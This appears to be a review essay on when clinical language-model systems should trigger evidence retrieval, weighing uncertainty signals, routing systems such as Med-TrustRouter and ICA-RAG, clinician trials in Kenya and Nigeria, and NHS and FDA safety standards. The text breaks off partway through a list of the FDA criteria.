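| Question set | Accuracy, never retrieving | Accuracy, always retrieving | AUROC of the margin | Answers repaired | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
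| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 | 23 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 | 11 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 | 66 | 13 |

Retrieval added 11.2 points on the specialist questions, where the margin was no better than guessing. The margin worked well on the two easier sets, but retrieval changed the scores there so little that both changes could be due to chance.

The counts of repaired and broken answers do not match the stated changes in accuracy. On MedXpertQA, 66 repaired answers minus 13 broken ones is a net gain of 53 out of 500, or 10.6 points rather than the stated 11.2. The counts also imply a gain of 1.2 points on MedQA instead of 2.4, and a loss of 0.4 on MMLU-Pro instead of 1.4. The counts and the stated changes agree on the direction for each benchmark, but anything calculated from the counts is approximate.

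She and colleagues tested agreement on only 200 of the MedXpertQA questions, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.522. The other four signals had AUROCs of about 0.39, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so any of these figures could easily be off by 0.1. The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.39 in this test, 0.45 in another and 0.51 on all 500 questions.

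The researchers attribute the result for agreement to the model repeating the same wrong answer in every run. Checking for agreement would indeed miss such errors, but an AUROC near 0.5 does not show that they caused the result. The AUROC would also be near 0.5 if the runs disagreed as often on questions the model got right as on those it got wrong.

Five methods of correcting the margin did not help either, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507. Some reversed or reshaped the ranking of the answers, which cannot add information that the ranking lacks. Another gave the margin more weight on questions that resembled MedQA, but the specialist questions all looked about equally unlike MedQA.

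### How much a better signal could have gained

These AUROCs measure how well a signal predicts errors, not how well it predicts a benefit from retrieval. The counts roughly indicate what any trigger could have achieved.

| Question set | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even error rate | Actual error rate | Net gain, always retrieving | Net gain, perfect error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
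| MedQA | 17% | 5% | 22% | 28% | +6 | +23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11% | 3% | 22% | 19% | −2 | +11 |
| MedXpertQA | 15% | 18% | 53% | 85% | +53 | +66 |

The last column assumes a signal that triggers retrieval for every wrong answer and no right one. On MedXpertQA, such a signal would have produced only 13 more correct answers than always retrieving. The model was wrong so often that the signal would have triggered retrieval for nearly every question. Many of those searches would have been useless, because 360 of the 426 wrong answers stayed wrong after retrieval.

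She and colleagues say that triggered retrieval captured almost none of the available gain on these questions, but this result depends on the threshold. When they tested the margin on all 500 questions, the best threshold was the highest one, which triggered retrieval every time and captured the whole gain.

In the 200-question test, the paper reports 17.5% accuracy when agreement between five runs decides whether to retrieve, compared with 19.4% for retrieving at random and 27.0% for always retrieving. The low score is possible because this method never retrieves when all five runs match, whatever the threshold. If the runs matched on most questions, it would have missed most of the gain from retrieval. But the paper also reports 17.5% for all three signals based on probabilities. At the highest threshold, those signals should have triggered retrieval for practically every question and scored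 about as well as always retrieving. The comparison with random retrieval is therefore unreliable.

A trigger could have helped more on the easier questions, although She and colleagues saw little practical value in one there. The margin had an AUROC of 0.89 on MMLU-Pro, so it might flag about 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If the answers that retrieval repaired were spread evenly among the wrong ones, and those it broke evenly among the right ones, retrieving only for flagged questions would repair about nine answers and break about three. Always retrieving caused a net loss of two correct answers. The real gain from a trigger would probably be smaller, since retrieval is more likely to change an answer the model was unsure of. The paper does not report the accuracy of triggered retrieval on MedQA or MMLU-Pro, where it had the best chance of beating both always retrieving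 and never retrieving.

### Whether to retrieve every time

She and colleagues advise developers to test a trigger on the hardest questions available and to distrust one with an AUROC below 0.55. In specialties where nobody has tested the model's confidence, they would retrieve by default, because an unnecessary search often does less harm than missing critical information. They treat the harm of searching mainly as delay, but retrieval also changed 17 right answers to wrong ones on MedQA and 13 on each of the other sets.

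Whether always retrieving is a good default depends more on how often the model is wrong. The break-even error rate was about 22% on both easier sets, close to the 23% that fits Kim and colleagues' results. A strong model may be wrong less often than that on the cases a hospital sees, and conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points on the JAMA cases. By contrast, Qwen2.5-32B scored 14.8% on MedXpertQA, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so a hospital would have little reason to use that model for specialist questions.

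The break-even rate also depends on what the search returns. In *Decisions by Discrimination*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) added textbook passages to the prompts of five open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models reasoned before answering, and the passages lowered their average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.4% on MedQA and from 55.7% to 49.3% on MedBullets, another set of clinical questions. These models were wrong often enough that retrieval would have helped if the break-even rate were 22%, so the passages must have been less helpful or more harmful than those that gave the 22% rate. On MedXpertQA, average accuracy stayed near 18% with or without the passages.

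She and colleagues used an unusual library of 10,000 documents from MedQA's training set. Retrieval therefore probably gave the model other exam questions rather than guidelines or textbooks. Such questions may show a model how to approach an exam question as well as supply facts, so a hospital could not count on the same benefit from its guideline library.

The researchers also tested the stated confidence of five larger models, using 200 questions from each set.

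| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

Stated confidence was a poor guide on the specialist questions for nearly all five models. It was also poor on MedQA for DeepSeek and Kimi, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, although DeepSeek's result there rests on only about eight errors. The table confirms that stated confidence can be unreliable on hard questions, but it doesn't show whether retrieval would have helped, because the researchers report no accuracy with retrieval for these models.

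They also did not measure agreement between runs for these models, so the evidence against using agreement comes from one model on 200 questions. All the questions were multiple choice, and disagreement between diagnoses might be a better or worse warning on open-ended cases.

### Predicting the benefit of retrieval

Instead of predicting errors, a trigger can try to predict whether retrieval will help. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, built a system for this called Med-TrustRouter. It collects five answers to each question and picks one:

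- the model's own first answer
- an answer based on a retrieved passage
- an answer that reviews a supplied chain of reasoning
- a second model's decision to confirm or change the first answer
- an answer that weighs the passage against what the model already knows.

The choice depends on 53 features, such as whether the answers agree and whether the second model trusts the passage. For each way of answering, 30 simple statistical models estimate the chance of a right answer. The researchers fit each of these to a different random sample of questions with known answers. If μ(a) is the average estimate for option a and σ(a) is the standard deviation of the estimates, the option's score is

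s(a) = μ(a) − μ(first answer) − 0.25σ(a).

An option scores well if it is likely to beat the first answer and the 30 estimates are similar. The system normally switches to the best option only if that option scores at least 0.02 more than the first answer and has a standard deviation of at most 0.30.

Suppose the woman's first diagnosis has an estimated 60% chance of being right, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its score is −0.01. If the passage raises the chance to 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the new answer scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 and the system switches to it. If the passage raises the chance only to 62%, with the same standard deviation, the new answer scores 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. That is only 0.01 higher than the first diagnosis's score, so the system keeps the first diagnosis.

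The system skips the usual test only when the second model judges the passage trustworthy. It then chooses between the answer based on the passage and the one based on the supplied reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on three ordinary question sets and four sets in which a language model had written misleading passages or chains of reasoning. The table gives the results for the ordinary sets and the two with misleading passages.

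| Question set | Never retrieving | Always retrieving | Med-TrustRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| MedMCQA | 74.9% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| PubMedQA | 48.1% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| MedQA with misleading passages | 86.4% | 54.7% | 88.1% |
| Harder questions with misleading passages | 72.9% | 34.1% | 68.2% |

On the three ordinary sets combined, the percentages imply 493 right answers out of 712 without retrieval, 549 with constant retrieval and 555 with Med-TrustRouter. Most of the gain from retrieval came on PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers. When the sources were sound, using them selectively therefore produced only six more right answers than always using them. Med-TrustRouter's main advantage was that it often ignored misleading passages.

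The system still did some harm, even though it kept its first answer by default. Across the four misleading sets, it changed between 4.0% and 12.9% of its correct first answers to wrong ones. On the harder questions with misleading passages, it did worse than never retrieving, although the difference was only four questions out of 85.

Agreement among the five answers still influenced the choice. In one version of the system, it was among the most influential features, along with the model's confidence and whether the answer based on retrieval differed from the others. The five answers come from different prompts and two models, so comparing them can reveal some errors that identical runs would share. Simple voting averaged at most 77.2% accuracy over all seven sets, compared with 78.9% for Med-TrustRouter. Choosing a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have reached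 90.9%, so the system still missed many correct answers that it had already generated.

The system makes about 5.8 model calls per question because it runs nearly everything before deciding what to use. A hospital would also need a collection of cases with known diagnoses to fit the estimates. All the main results are for multiple-choice questions.

### Judging whether a patient's record is complete

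A trigger can also ignore the model's answers and look only at the patient's record. Jia, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FIND*, designed such a system for diagnosis, which they later renamed ICA-RAG. A small classifier gives each sentence in the record one of three labels: A for findings critical to the diagnosis, B for findings that are useful in a search, and C for everything else. If a record has n sentences, the completeness score is

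(α × number of A + β × number of B + γ × number of C) / (α × n),

where α, β and γ are the weights for the three labels. Above a high threshold, the model diagnoses the patient without retrieval. Below it, the system retrieves. Below a second, lower threshold, it also warns that the record contains little critical information and that the diagnosis may be wrong.

The researchers created the classifier's training labels by removing one sentence at a time from each record. When the model diagnosed the full record correctly, they labeled a sentence A if the model failed without it and C if the model still succeeded. When the model failed even with the full record, they used each sentence to search a medical library, and labeled it B if the search returned documents about the right disease and C otherwise.

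This method can undervalue important findings. If a note mentions the woman's knee operation twice, the method might label both sentences C, because removing either one leaves the other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say someone has to check and correct the labels.

The score also falls when a record contains more routine text. Suppose A, B and C sentences have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the woman's note has four A sentences, two B and four C. Her score is 5/10, or 0.5. Adding five C sentences about her meals and insurance would lower it to 0.33, although no medical fact is missing. The classifier also labels only the sentences in the note, so it cannot identify an operation that the note leaves out.

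Jia and colleagues tested the system on three collections of Chinese medical records, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with the model alone and with LongRAG, which always retrieves. They also tested two systems that retrieve based on the model's uncertainty: DRAGIN, which uses the entropy of the token probabilities, and SEAKR, which uses the model's internal states. The table gives F1 scores for the suggested diagnoses, measured against the recorded ones.

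| System | CMEMR | ClinicalBench | CMB-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48.8 | 38.5 | 52.1 |
| LongRAG | 49.1 | 39.3 | 51.8 |
| DRAGIN | 47.0 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| SEAKR | 46.6 | 36.5 | 43.6 |
| ICA-RAG | 50.9 | 40.8 | 53.5 |

The two systems that retrieve when the model is uncertain usually did worse than the model alone. This gives little support for triggering retrieval on uncertainty in diagnosis, but neither system uses disagreement between final diagnoses, and their designers built them for simpler questions. ICA-RAG did better than every system in the table, but on CMB-Clin a prompt that told the model to consider atypical features scored 54.8 without retrieval.

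ICA-RAG provides the best comparison of always and sometimes retrieving. Removing its completeness check and retrieving for every patient in CMEMR lowered the score from 50.9 to 48.1, slightly below that of the model alone. Selective retrieval therefore beat both always and never retrieving, as expected if retrieval helps the flagged cases and harms the rest. However, the differences were small and the comparison used only one small model, so a stronger model would need its own test.

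### Letting the model request evidence

Another option is to have the model criticize its own diagnoses. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvidenceRL* as a baseline for a training method, using 1,000 intensive care patients with heart disease. The model first lists five diagnoses, then rates its confidence in each as high or low and marks those that need evidence. If it marks any, the software searches a cardiology library using the names of the uncertain diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The model then reads three passages and writes all five diagnoses again. If it marks none, the original list stands.

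The researchers tested eight open models and scored the first three diagnoses in each list. Compared with listing diagnoses without retrieval, self-critique raised the F1 scores of five models by 0.3 to 2.3 points. It lowered the smallest model's score by 0.5 points and the two GPT-oss models' scores by 9.5 and 6.5 points. Several of the gains were small enough to be due to chance, but the two large losses were not.

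Tamo and colleagues did not test retrieving for every patient, so their results cannot show whether retrieving only when the model requests it is better. They also did not rerun the model on the same patients without new passages, so some changes may have come from rewriting the list rather than from the evidence. Their training method, which rewards a model for diagnoses that are correct and supported by the evidence, raised the smallest model's score from 37.0 to 54.5, far more than self-critique did for any model.

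Self-critique has the same blind spot as agreement, because a model that is confidently wrong marks nothing as uncertain and the software never searches.

If a hospital checks the result by running the model again after retrieval, the diagnoses can agree and still be wrong, because every run may use the same misleading evidence. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives an example in which the model was asked which pharaoh a temple honored. The search returned evidence about a neighboring temple, and all five runs used it and named the wrong pharaoh.

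Across six sets of clinical, biomedical and general questions, 59% of the wrong answers produced with conventional vector search showed no disagreement over five runs. The share was 42% with a system that searched a knowledge graph. Julka acknowledges that some of these errors may have come from the model rather than the search. Checking whether the passages and the graph supported the answer exposed most of the errors. But only 7.7% of answers passed every check, and 91.9% of those were right.

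### Searching for what separates the diagnoses

The query matters as much as the decision to search. If the model's runs on the woman's case split between pulmonary embolism and pericarditis, a useful search would look for findings that occur in one disease but not the other.

DeepLens, a commercial system from John Snow Labs, includes a search of this kind. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system extracts the facts of a case, searches for general background and proposes about four diagnoses. The system then writes a single query meant to distinguish all of them. Its instructions discourage listing the diagnoses in the query and favor findings that would rule each one in or out. Finally, it compares the diagnoses and discards any supporting point that does not quote a fact from the case word for word.

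The example patient is a man in his 50s with painful mouth erosions, repeated infections, low antibody levels and a thymoma (a tumor of the thymus gland in the chest). The leading candidate was Good syndrome, in which a thymoma occurs with immune deficiency. The others included two blistering diseases. The query combined the biopsy findings with the words "hypogammaglobulinemia thymoma", and several of the papers it found were about those two conditions together. The final diagnosis was Good syndrome, but those two words nearly define that syndrome, so the search was less neutral than the design suggests.

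On 915 difficult cases, DeepLens ranked the right diagnosis first 60.1% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the same small model answering alone. Bayeshi and colleagues measured this gain for the whole system and did not test the query separately. The cases come from published reports, and they do not say whether they excluded those reports from the search. If they did not, the software could have found the article that contained the answer.

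The researchers also gave DeepLens ten cases that GPT-5.2 had missed and ten that GPT-5.2 had diagnosed correctly. DeepLens got eight of the missed cases right and all ten of the others. At those rates, its accuracy on the full set would be at least 80%, but it was 60%, so the 20 cases were probably easier for it than average.

Xiao and colleagues tested a related idea more carefully, although the model answering the questions read generated text rather than retrieved passages. GPT-5 mini first picked out the key findings in a question. Software then looked for textbook passages that mentioned both a finding and one of the answer options. GPT-5 mini used these passages to write a short note on what would favor each option over the others. For the woman, it might write that pain that eases on leaning forward favors pericarditis, while recent surgery favors a clot.

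The table shows the average accuracy of the five open models when they reasoned before answering.

| Added to the question | MedQA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 55.7% | 17.9% |
| Textbook passages | 66.4% | 49.3% | 18.1% |
| Notes separating the options | 75.5% | 61.2% | 20.4% |

The notes helped even though they came partly from the same passages that had lowered accuracy on two of the sets. They were much shorter than the passages, averaging 109 words for MedQA compared with 677. This suggests that a model can benefit from reference evidence when that evidence is condensed to the relevant differences.

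Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5 mini's own knowledge. The software found no suitable passage for 250 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, and in such cases GPT-5 mini could draw on what it already knew. To test this, the researchers had it write general background notes on the options without any passages. When the models answered without reasoning first, those notes raised average accuracy on MedQA only from 63.4% to 64.7%, while the notes separating the options raised it to 71.3%. The instruction to find differences therefore seems to matter, but the comparison does not show how much the textbook passages contributed, because the general notes lacked both the instruction and the passages.

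The notes could also have revealed the answers. GPT-5 mini wrote them without seeing the full case, but it did see the key findings and the options. With only the notes, the models got 41.1% of the MedQA questions right, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five options. With the notes and the case, they got 71.3% right, so the notes contained strong hints but were not enough on their own.

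When runs disagree, the conflicting diagnoses could be used as the candidates for this kind of search, since they are the ones that need to be told apart. Neither study tested this.

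## Trials with clinicians and studies in working clinics

No published trial appears to have tested retrieval triggered by disagreement between a model's runs. Trials with clinicians have mostly tested whether giving them a language model improves their decisions. The results matter for retrieval too, because a model's correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it.

Few studies of retrieval test it with clinicians. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found 157 studies of health care language models with retrieval from January 2024 to May 2026. Of these, 140 tested the system only offline, and 17 tested it prospectively, in a clinical workflow or in actual use.

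### Giving physicians a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomized trial, found almost no benefit from giving physicians a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group had a language model and conventional resources, and the other had only conventional resources. Graders scored their lists of diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

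The physicians therefore gained little from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. Both groups could consult medical references themselves, so the trial does not show what retrieval by the model would add.

Later trials have been more favorable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* had 92 physicians make decisions about tests and treatment in five cases based on real patients. According to Mitchell's hospital announcement, *Better Together* (2025), physicians with the model performed better and spent more time on the cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians improved their diagnostic scores on five cases after seeing a model's candidate diagnoses, and the gap between junior and senior physicians disappeared. But no group retried the cases without the model, so some of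 that gain may have come from a second attempt.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes the largest of these trials. The trial used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources such as internet search, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial tools with retrieval. Specialists and other physicians had already rated the possible actions in each case. Software scored each plan on how many appropriate actions it included and how many inappropriate ones it avoided, giving the most weight to mistakes that could cause severe harm.

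Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they often left out appropriate suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. When they used it, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Adding all its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the original plans or GPT-5.4 alone, so the physicians' plans also included something that GPT-5.4's lacked.

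Physicians who could use any resource chose their own tools and could combine several, so their results do not show what retrieval contributed. Wu and colleagues also scored whole management plans, including treatment and follow-up, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer diagnostic errors.

### Tools that search the medical literature

About two-thirds of American physicians use OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. A randomized trial has compared how OpenEvidence and GPT-4 affect physicians. The registry record in Tundra Space's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions* lists 41 participants and a completion date of December 2025. According to PlainTrial, six blinded raters score each physician's clinical reasoning. No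 results seem to have been published, and they may not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two products can differ in much more than whether they search.

Another registered study, Veeva's *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice*, examines whether medical residents who use OpenEvidence while caring for patients make clinically appropriate decisions. It also compares OpenEvidence's answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

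Comparisons that tested the products without clinicians conflict. In Wu and colleagues' cases, four clinical tools with retrieval made potentially severe errors less often than general models and were less affected by changes to a case that should not have altered the advice. But EMARKETER describes a 2026 comparison in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate, a clinical reference service. OpenEvidence's cofounder told Spichak (2026) that the comparison had an "obvious data contamination issue", meaning that the general models may have seen test questions in training. Neither comparison switched retrieval on and off within the same product.

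*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes one small experiment that tested the retrieved passages separately from the model that would normally read them. A radiologist answered 53 of 104 questions correctly unaided, and 71 when given the passages that the system had retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, but no answer from a model.

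Some of this gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. But at the rates seen in the PubMed study among doctors who answered again without searching, the radiologist would have gained only about two correct answers, so most of the improvement probably came from the passages. The experiment included only one radiologist and did not measure disagreement between runs.

### A guideline tool compared with junior clinicians

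*Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (Tung, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared a retrieval tool with five junior clinicians. The task was to decide whether and when to order a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, which measures a protein in the blood to screen for prostate cancer, for 44 fictional patients. The clinicians answered first from memory and then with any references they wanted. The tool searched European and American guidelines and answered every case five times.

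| Who answered | Answers that agreed with a guideline |
|---|---|
| Clinicians from memory | 137 of 220 (62.3%) |
| Clinicians with references | 163 of 220 (74.1%) |
| Tool with retrieval | 210 of 220 (95.5%) |

The study measured agreement with either guideline, not whether anyone diagnosed cancer correctly. It also didn't test the tool without retrieval, so the model might have done nearly as well from memory. The comparison with clinicians probably makes the tool look better than it is, because they spent an average of only 28 seconds per case with references, five seconds more than without them. They can hardly have read much of the guidelines, which are 239 and 47 pages long.

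The tool's five runs agreed on all 44 cases, including the two it got wrong. Disagreement between runs would therefore have flagged neither error, and its AUROC for detecting errors would have been 0.5. For the same reason, the 220 answers amount to only 44 independent results, 42 of them correct.

Neither error came from missing evidence, so searching again probably would not have helped either patient. In one case, a fixed rule about age and life expectancy stopped the tool from recommending a test for a 72-year-old with strong risk factors. In the other, the tool retrieved a passage that gave 3.0 as the usual PSA threshold, but still treated a 55-year-old's level of 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended an unnecessary repeat test.

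A different model might have caught the second error. Wu and colleagues found that, on their own cases, having a different model review a plan raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did.

### Primary care clinics in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on errors with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

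AI Consult's developers wrote a summary of relevant guidelines into its prompt instead of having it search for sources, so the model gets reference evidence whether or not it is uncertain. This may be enough for common conditions, but one clinician reported problems with its advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies and asked for Kenyan guidelines. Retrieval might fill such gaps, but the study did not test this.

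Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians reviewed notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies error rates of roughly 35% without the tool and 29% with it.

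Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32%. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by prompting clinicians to collect case evidence. However, clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and the reviewers saw only the notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation of the same care. When two reviewers rated the same visit, they agreed on whether the diagnosis was wrong only slightly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

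Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial at Penda with patients' health as its main outcome. The trial included 103 clinical officers, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

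Experts also reviewed 2,000 of the notes, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Few treatments failed in either group, so better diagnoses may have helped some patients without measurably changing the failure rate. The researchers' simulations suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

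This version of AI Consult also relied on prompts written to match national guidelines. It ran at a temperature of 0.1, so its answers probably varied less between repeated runs than they would have at a higher temperature. Neither Kenyan study measured disagreement between runs or compared the tool with and without retrieval.

### Independent examinations and laboratory tests in Nigeria

Reviewers who read only the notes can't know what the clinician failed to ask or record. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

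After the feedback, health workers changed the recorded diagnoses for 41% of patients and the prescriptions for 54%, but the physicians saw little improvement. Before the feedback, 43% of plans lacked a needed diagnosis and 19% included a wrong or unnecessary one, and neither rate changed measurably afterward.

Physicians at a university and teaching hospital reviewed the records of 59 of these patients, chosen because the first physician had found serious problems or a large difference between the two plans. These reviewers found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the original ones. The physicians who had examined the patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the gap between the two groups of physicians came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the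 examining physicians may have known better which treatments would work for these patients. Either way, the improvements that reviewers of notes found in Kenya may look smaller to someone who has examined the patient.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. Feedback from the model raised the share of patients for whom health workers ordered an anemia test from 9.1% to 14.5%. But the share who had anemia and for whom the health worker ordered no test barely fell, from 10.0% to 9.8%. That share was also 10.0% for the on-site physicians, so their judgment was not a perfect standard.

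Missing case evidence seems to explain only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the on-site physician had noted, its feedback improved, but the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians' narrowed only slightly. They did not isolate the effect of retrieval or measure disagreement between runs, so their results do not show whether a guideline search would have narrowed the gap further.

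### How clinicians respond to warnings and citations

No clinician in these trials was told how much a model's runs disagreed. The nearest equivalent in a working clinic is AI Consult's traffic light, but each color comes from a single run and rates the clinician's work rather than the model's certainty. The table shows how often Korom and colleagues' reviewers found an error, grouped by the last color for each part of the visit.

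| Last alert | History | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The alert colors predicted errors in everything except the choice of tests. But reviewers found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits where the diagnosis was rated green. A system that looked things up only after a yellow or red alert would not have helped those patients.

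Showing clinicians the alerts made little difference at first. Whether or not the clinician could see them, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors also grew, from 6% in the first month, which could be chance, to 16% later.

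In the randomized trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 289 of those the clinician had followed only part of the advice.

Clinicians can also accept bad advice. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%. They may have underreported errors because they had to document each one they reported; at the end of the study, 56% agreed that the model's feedback contained errors.

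Advice that changes can annoy clinicians. One clinician in Kenya complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". The tool checks the record again as the clinician adds to it, so the new advice may have reflected new facts. If a hospital displayed conflicting diagnoses from repeated runs on the same facts, clinicians might find it even harder to know what to do.

Showing physicians several possible diagnoses may not help much. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's differential diagnosis for radiology cases were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Those who saw the model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate. Both differences could be due to chance. The experiment also did not test a warning about disagreement, because the differential diagnoses did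 not come from comparing the model's runs.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues came closer to showing clinicians a disagreement. In their randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model diagnosed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Such a synthesis can show where the assessments differ, but the clinician still has to recognize any stable error the model has made.

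There is even less evidence about citations. Wu and colleagues note that users value citations, but did not evaluate their effect. The radiologist who read retrieved passages did better with them, but had no answer from a model to check against them. None of these trials measured whether a citation helps clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis or makes them more likely to trust it. Either seems possible, since a doctor might open the source and notice that it does not apply to the patient, or see only the link and assume that it does.

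## Building a safety case for retrieval on disagreement

No trial has tested retrieval triggered by disagreement, so a hospital that wanted to use it would have to argue for its safety from smaller pieces of evidence. Such an argument is called a safety case. It starts with a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It then lists the hazards, or ways the system could contribute to harm, and gives a control for each, with evidence that the control works.

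The stated use matters because the same software can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. A specialist with a day to think can check a suggested diagnosis far more carefully than a nurse who has two minutes to decide which patient to see first.

### The English clinical risk standards

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes England's two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software, including software that supports clinical decisions. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to organizations that use the software, such as hospitals and primary care practices, which must assess and manage the risks of using it. Under both standards, the safety documents include a hazard log and a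 safety case report.

The law currently requires health and care bodies only to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England calls them mandatory. Recent laws allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover software suppliers, and NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards. Suppliers already have a strong reason to comply, because the NHS warns developers that its organizations cannot use a product that fails to meet DCB0129.

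The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Participants found that the standards lacked rules for AI and needed stronger monitoring of software already in use. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* reports that the UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care. The UK's medicines and devices regulator is also starting a new phase of its AI program, which will focus on monitoring products after launch.

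### The American guidance

In the United States, a developer first has to work out whether the software is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it decides this in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance for companies and its own staff. Under American law, software that supports clinical decisions is generally not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

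1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the waveform of an ECG.
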